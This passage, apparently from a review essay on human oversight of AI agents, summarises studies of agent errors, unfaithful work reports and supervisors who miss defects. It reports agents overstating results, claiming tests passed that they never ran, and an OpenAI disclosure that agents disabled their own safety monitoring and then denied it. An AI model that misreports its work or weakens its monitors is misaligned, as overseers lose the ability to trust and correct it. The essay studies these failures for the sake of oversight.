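Delay also matters for ordinary mistakes. In the software tasks, agents got 3.0 percent of steps wrong when the previous step was correct, but 40.4 percent when it was wrong. Some of this clustering must come from difficult stretches of work rather than from one error causing the next, but an early warning would help in either case. A supervisor who checks only the last step may see nothing unusual, because in 84.1 percent of the failed software and computer-use runs, that step looked correct on its own.

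Quick feedback from the environment seems to have mattered more than whether the agents noticed their own mistakes. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76 percent of cases but still solved the task 72 percent of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. Agents operating computers usually noticed their mistakes, but they had less feedback and solved only 19 percent of their tasks. None of these measurements covers the delay between an agent noticing a problem and telling a person about it.

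### Telling the truth

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found that 162 (37 percent) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. The consequences varied widely. One agent reported 14 unfinished tasks when there were 10. Another reported that a new fix was running and healthy on the live system, but the health check had covered an older version.

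In a separate set of 339 disputed claims that agents later admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. The agents had often done real work. For example, one merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Resolving a disputed claim typically took three more messages from the user.

The 435 reports came from the same collection of sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently. The developers in that collection volunteered to share their logs from public projects, so results may differ for company software.

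Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used a benchmark whose database shows whether a task is really complete. Agents that explicitly signalled completion claimed success in 76 percent of their failed tasks. That figure counts only failed tasks, so it isn't comparable with the 37 percent. Rates for individual models ranged from 13 to 89 percent, which suggests that false reports depend heavily on the model and are not an unavoidable result of using language.

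An agent can give a false report without lying. *MCAIR* (2026) defines the problem as a mismatch between the final report and the recorded actions, and does not treat it as evidence of intentional deception. For example, an agent may add up only half of a table without noticing and report the wrong total, as a person could.

Sometimes an agent makes false statements about its own actions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers the company's disclosure that an agent weakened safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour. One incident can't show how common such denials are, but it shows that an agent can speak fluently about the right subject and still leave its supervisor worse informed. A false denial discourages people from checking, whereas the silence of Norman's autopilot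 only failed to prompt the crew to look at the wheel.

These studies did not measure how often human colleagues give false reports, so they can't show that agents are worse. The first officer in the simulated fuel leak said he was having no trouble while he was correcting for the leak.

### Comparing a report with a control wheel

The control wheel in Norman's fuel leak case was part of the steering, so its position accurately showed the autopilot's correction, but someone had to look at it and interpret it. A written report can attract attention and explain a problem in plain words, but the agent writes it separately from doing the work, so it may not match what the agent did.

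The log of an agent's actions is the closest thing it has to a control wheel. The surrounding software records each action as it happens, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that the agent does not write this record. In one session, an agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run them.

A log can also mislead in ways that a control wheel can't. It may record a command without showing whether it worked. An agent with enough access can interfere with the systems that monitor it, as the OpenAI case shows, whereas an autopilot could not disconnect the wheel from its own steering. If an agent calculates an answer from incomplete data, the answer will match a log of those data, so comparing the two won't reveal what is missing. The drifting bank sensor in the masking model created a similar blind spot.

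Logs are also long, which is why people read the report instead. Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a program that compares each claim in a report with the log. It found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. An AI checker in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study did much worse. It accepted 66 of 99 hard-to-match claims, while a human coder accepted 36. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the checker's verdicts.

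### Do supervisors notice the errors?

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the basic checks but contained a defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants checked the code beyond what the researchers required. This extra checking produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they failed to recognize it. Many relied on the passing checks, although they had been told that these covered only basic functions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found the same habit among working developers, some of whom treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

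A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible one, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is a weak result, but it fits Norman's later worry about complacency.

People can also miss a problem when they can see the agent's account of its work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked people to use an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate, and only three of the six users noticed. In another task, a user believed from a log entry that an online shopping cart held three items when it held two.

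The researchers then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, 12 people found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the original display. With so few participants, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.
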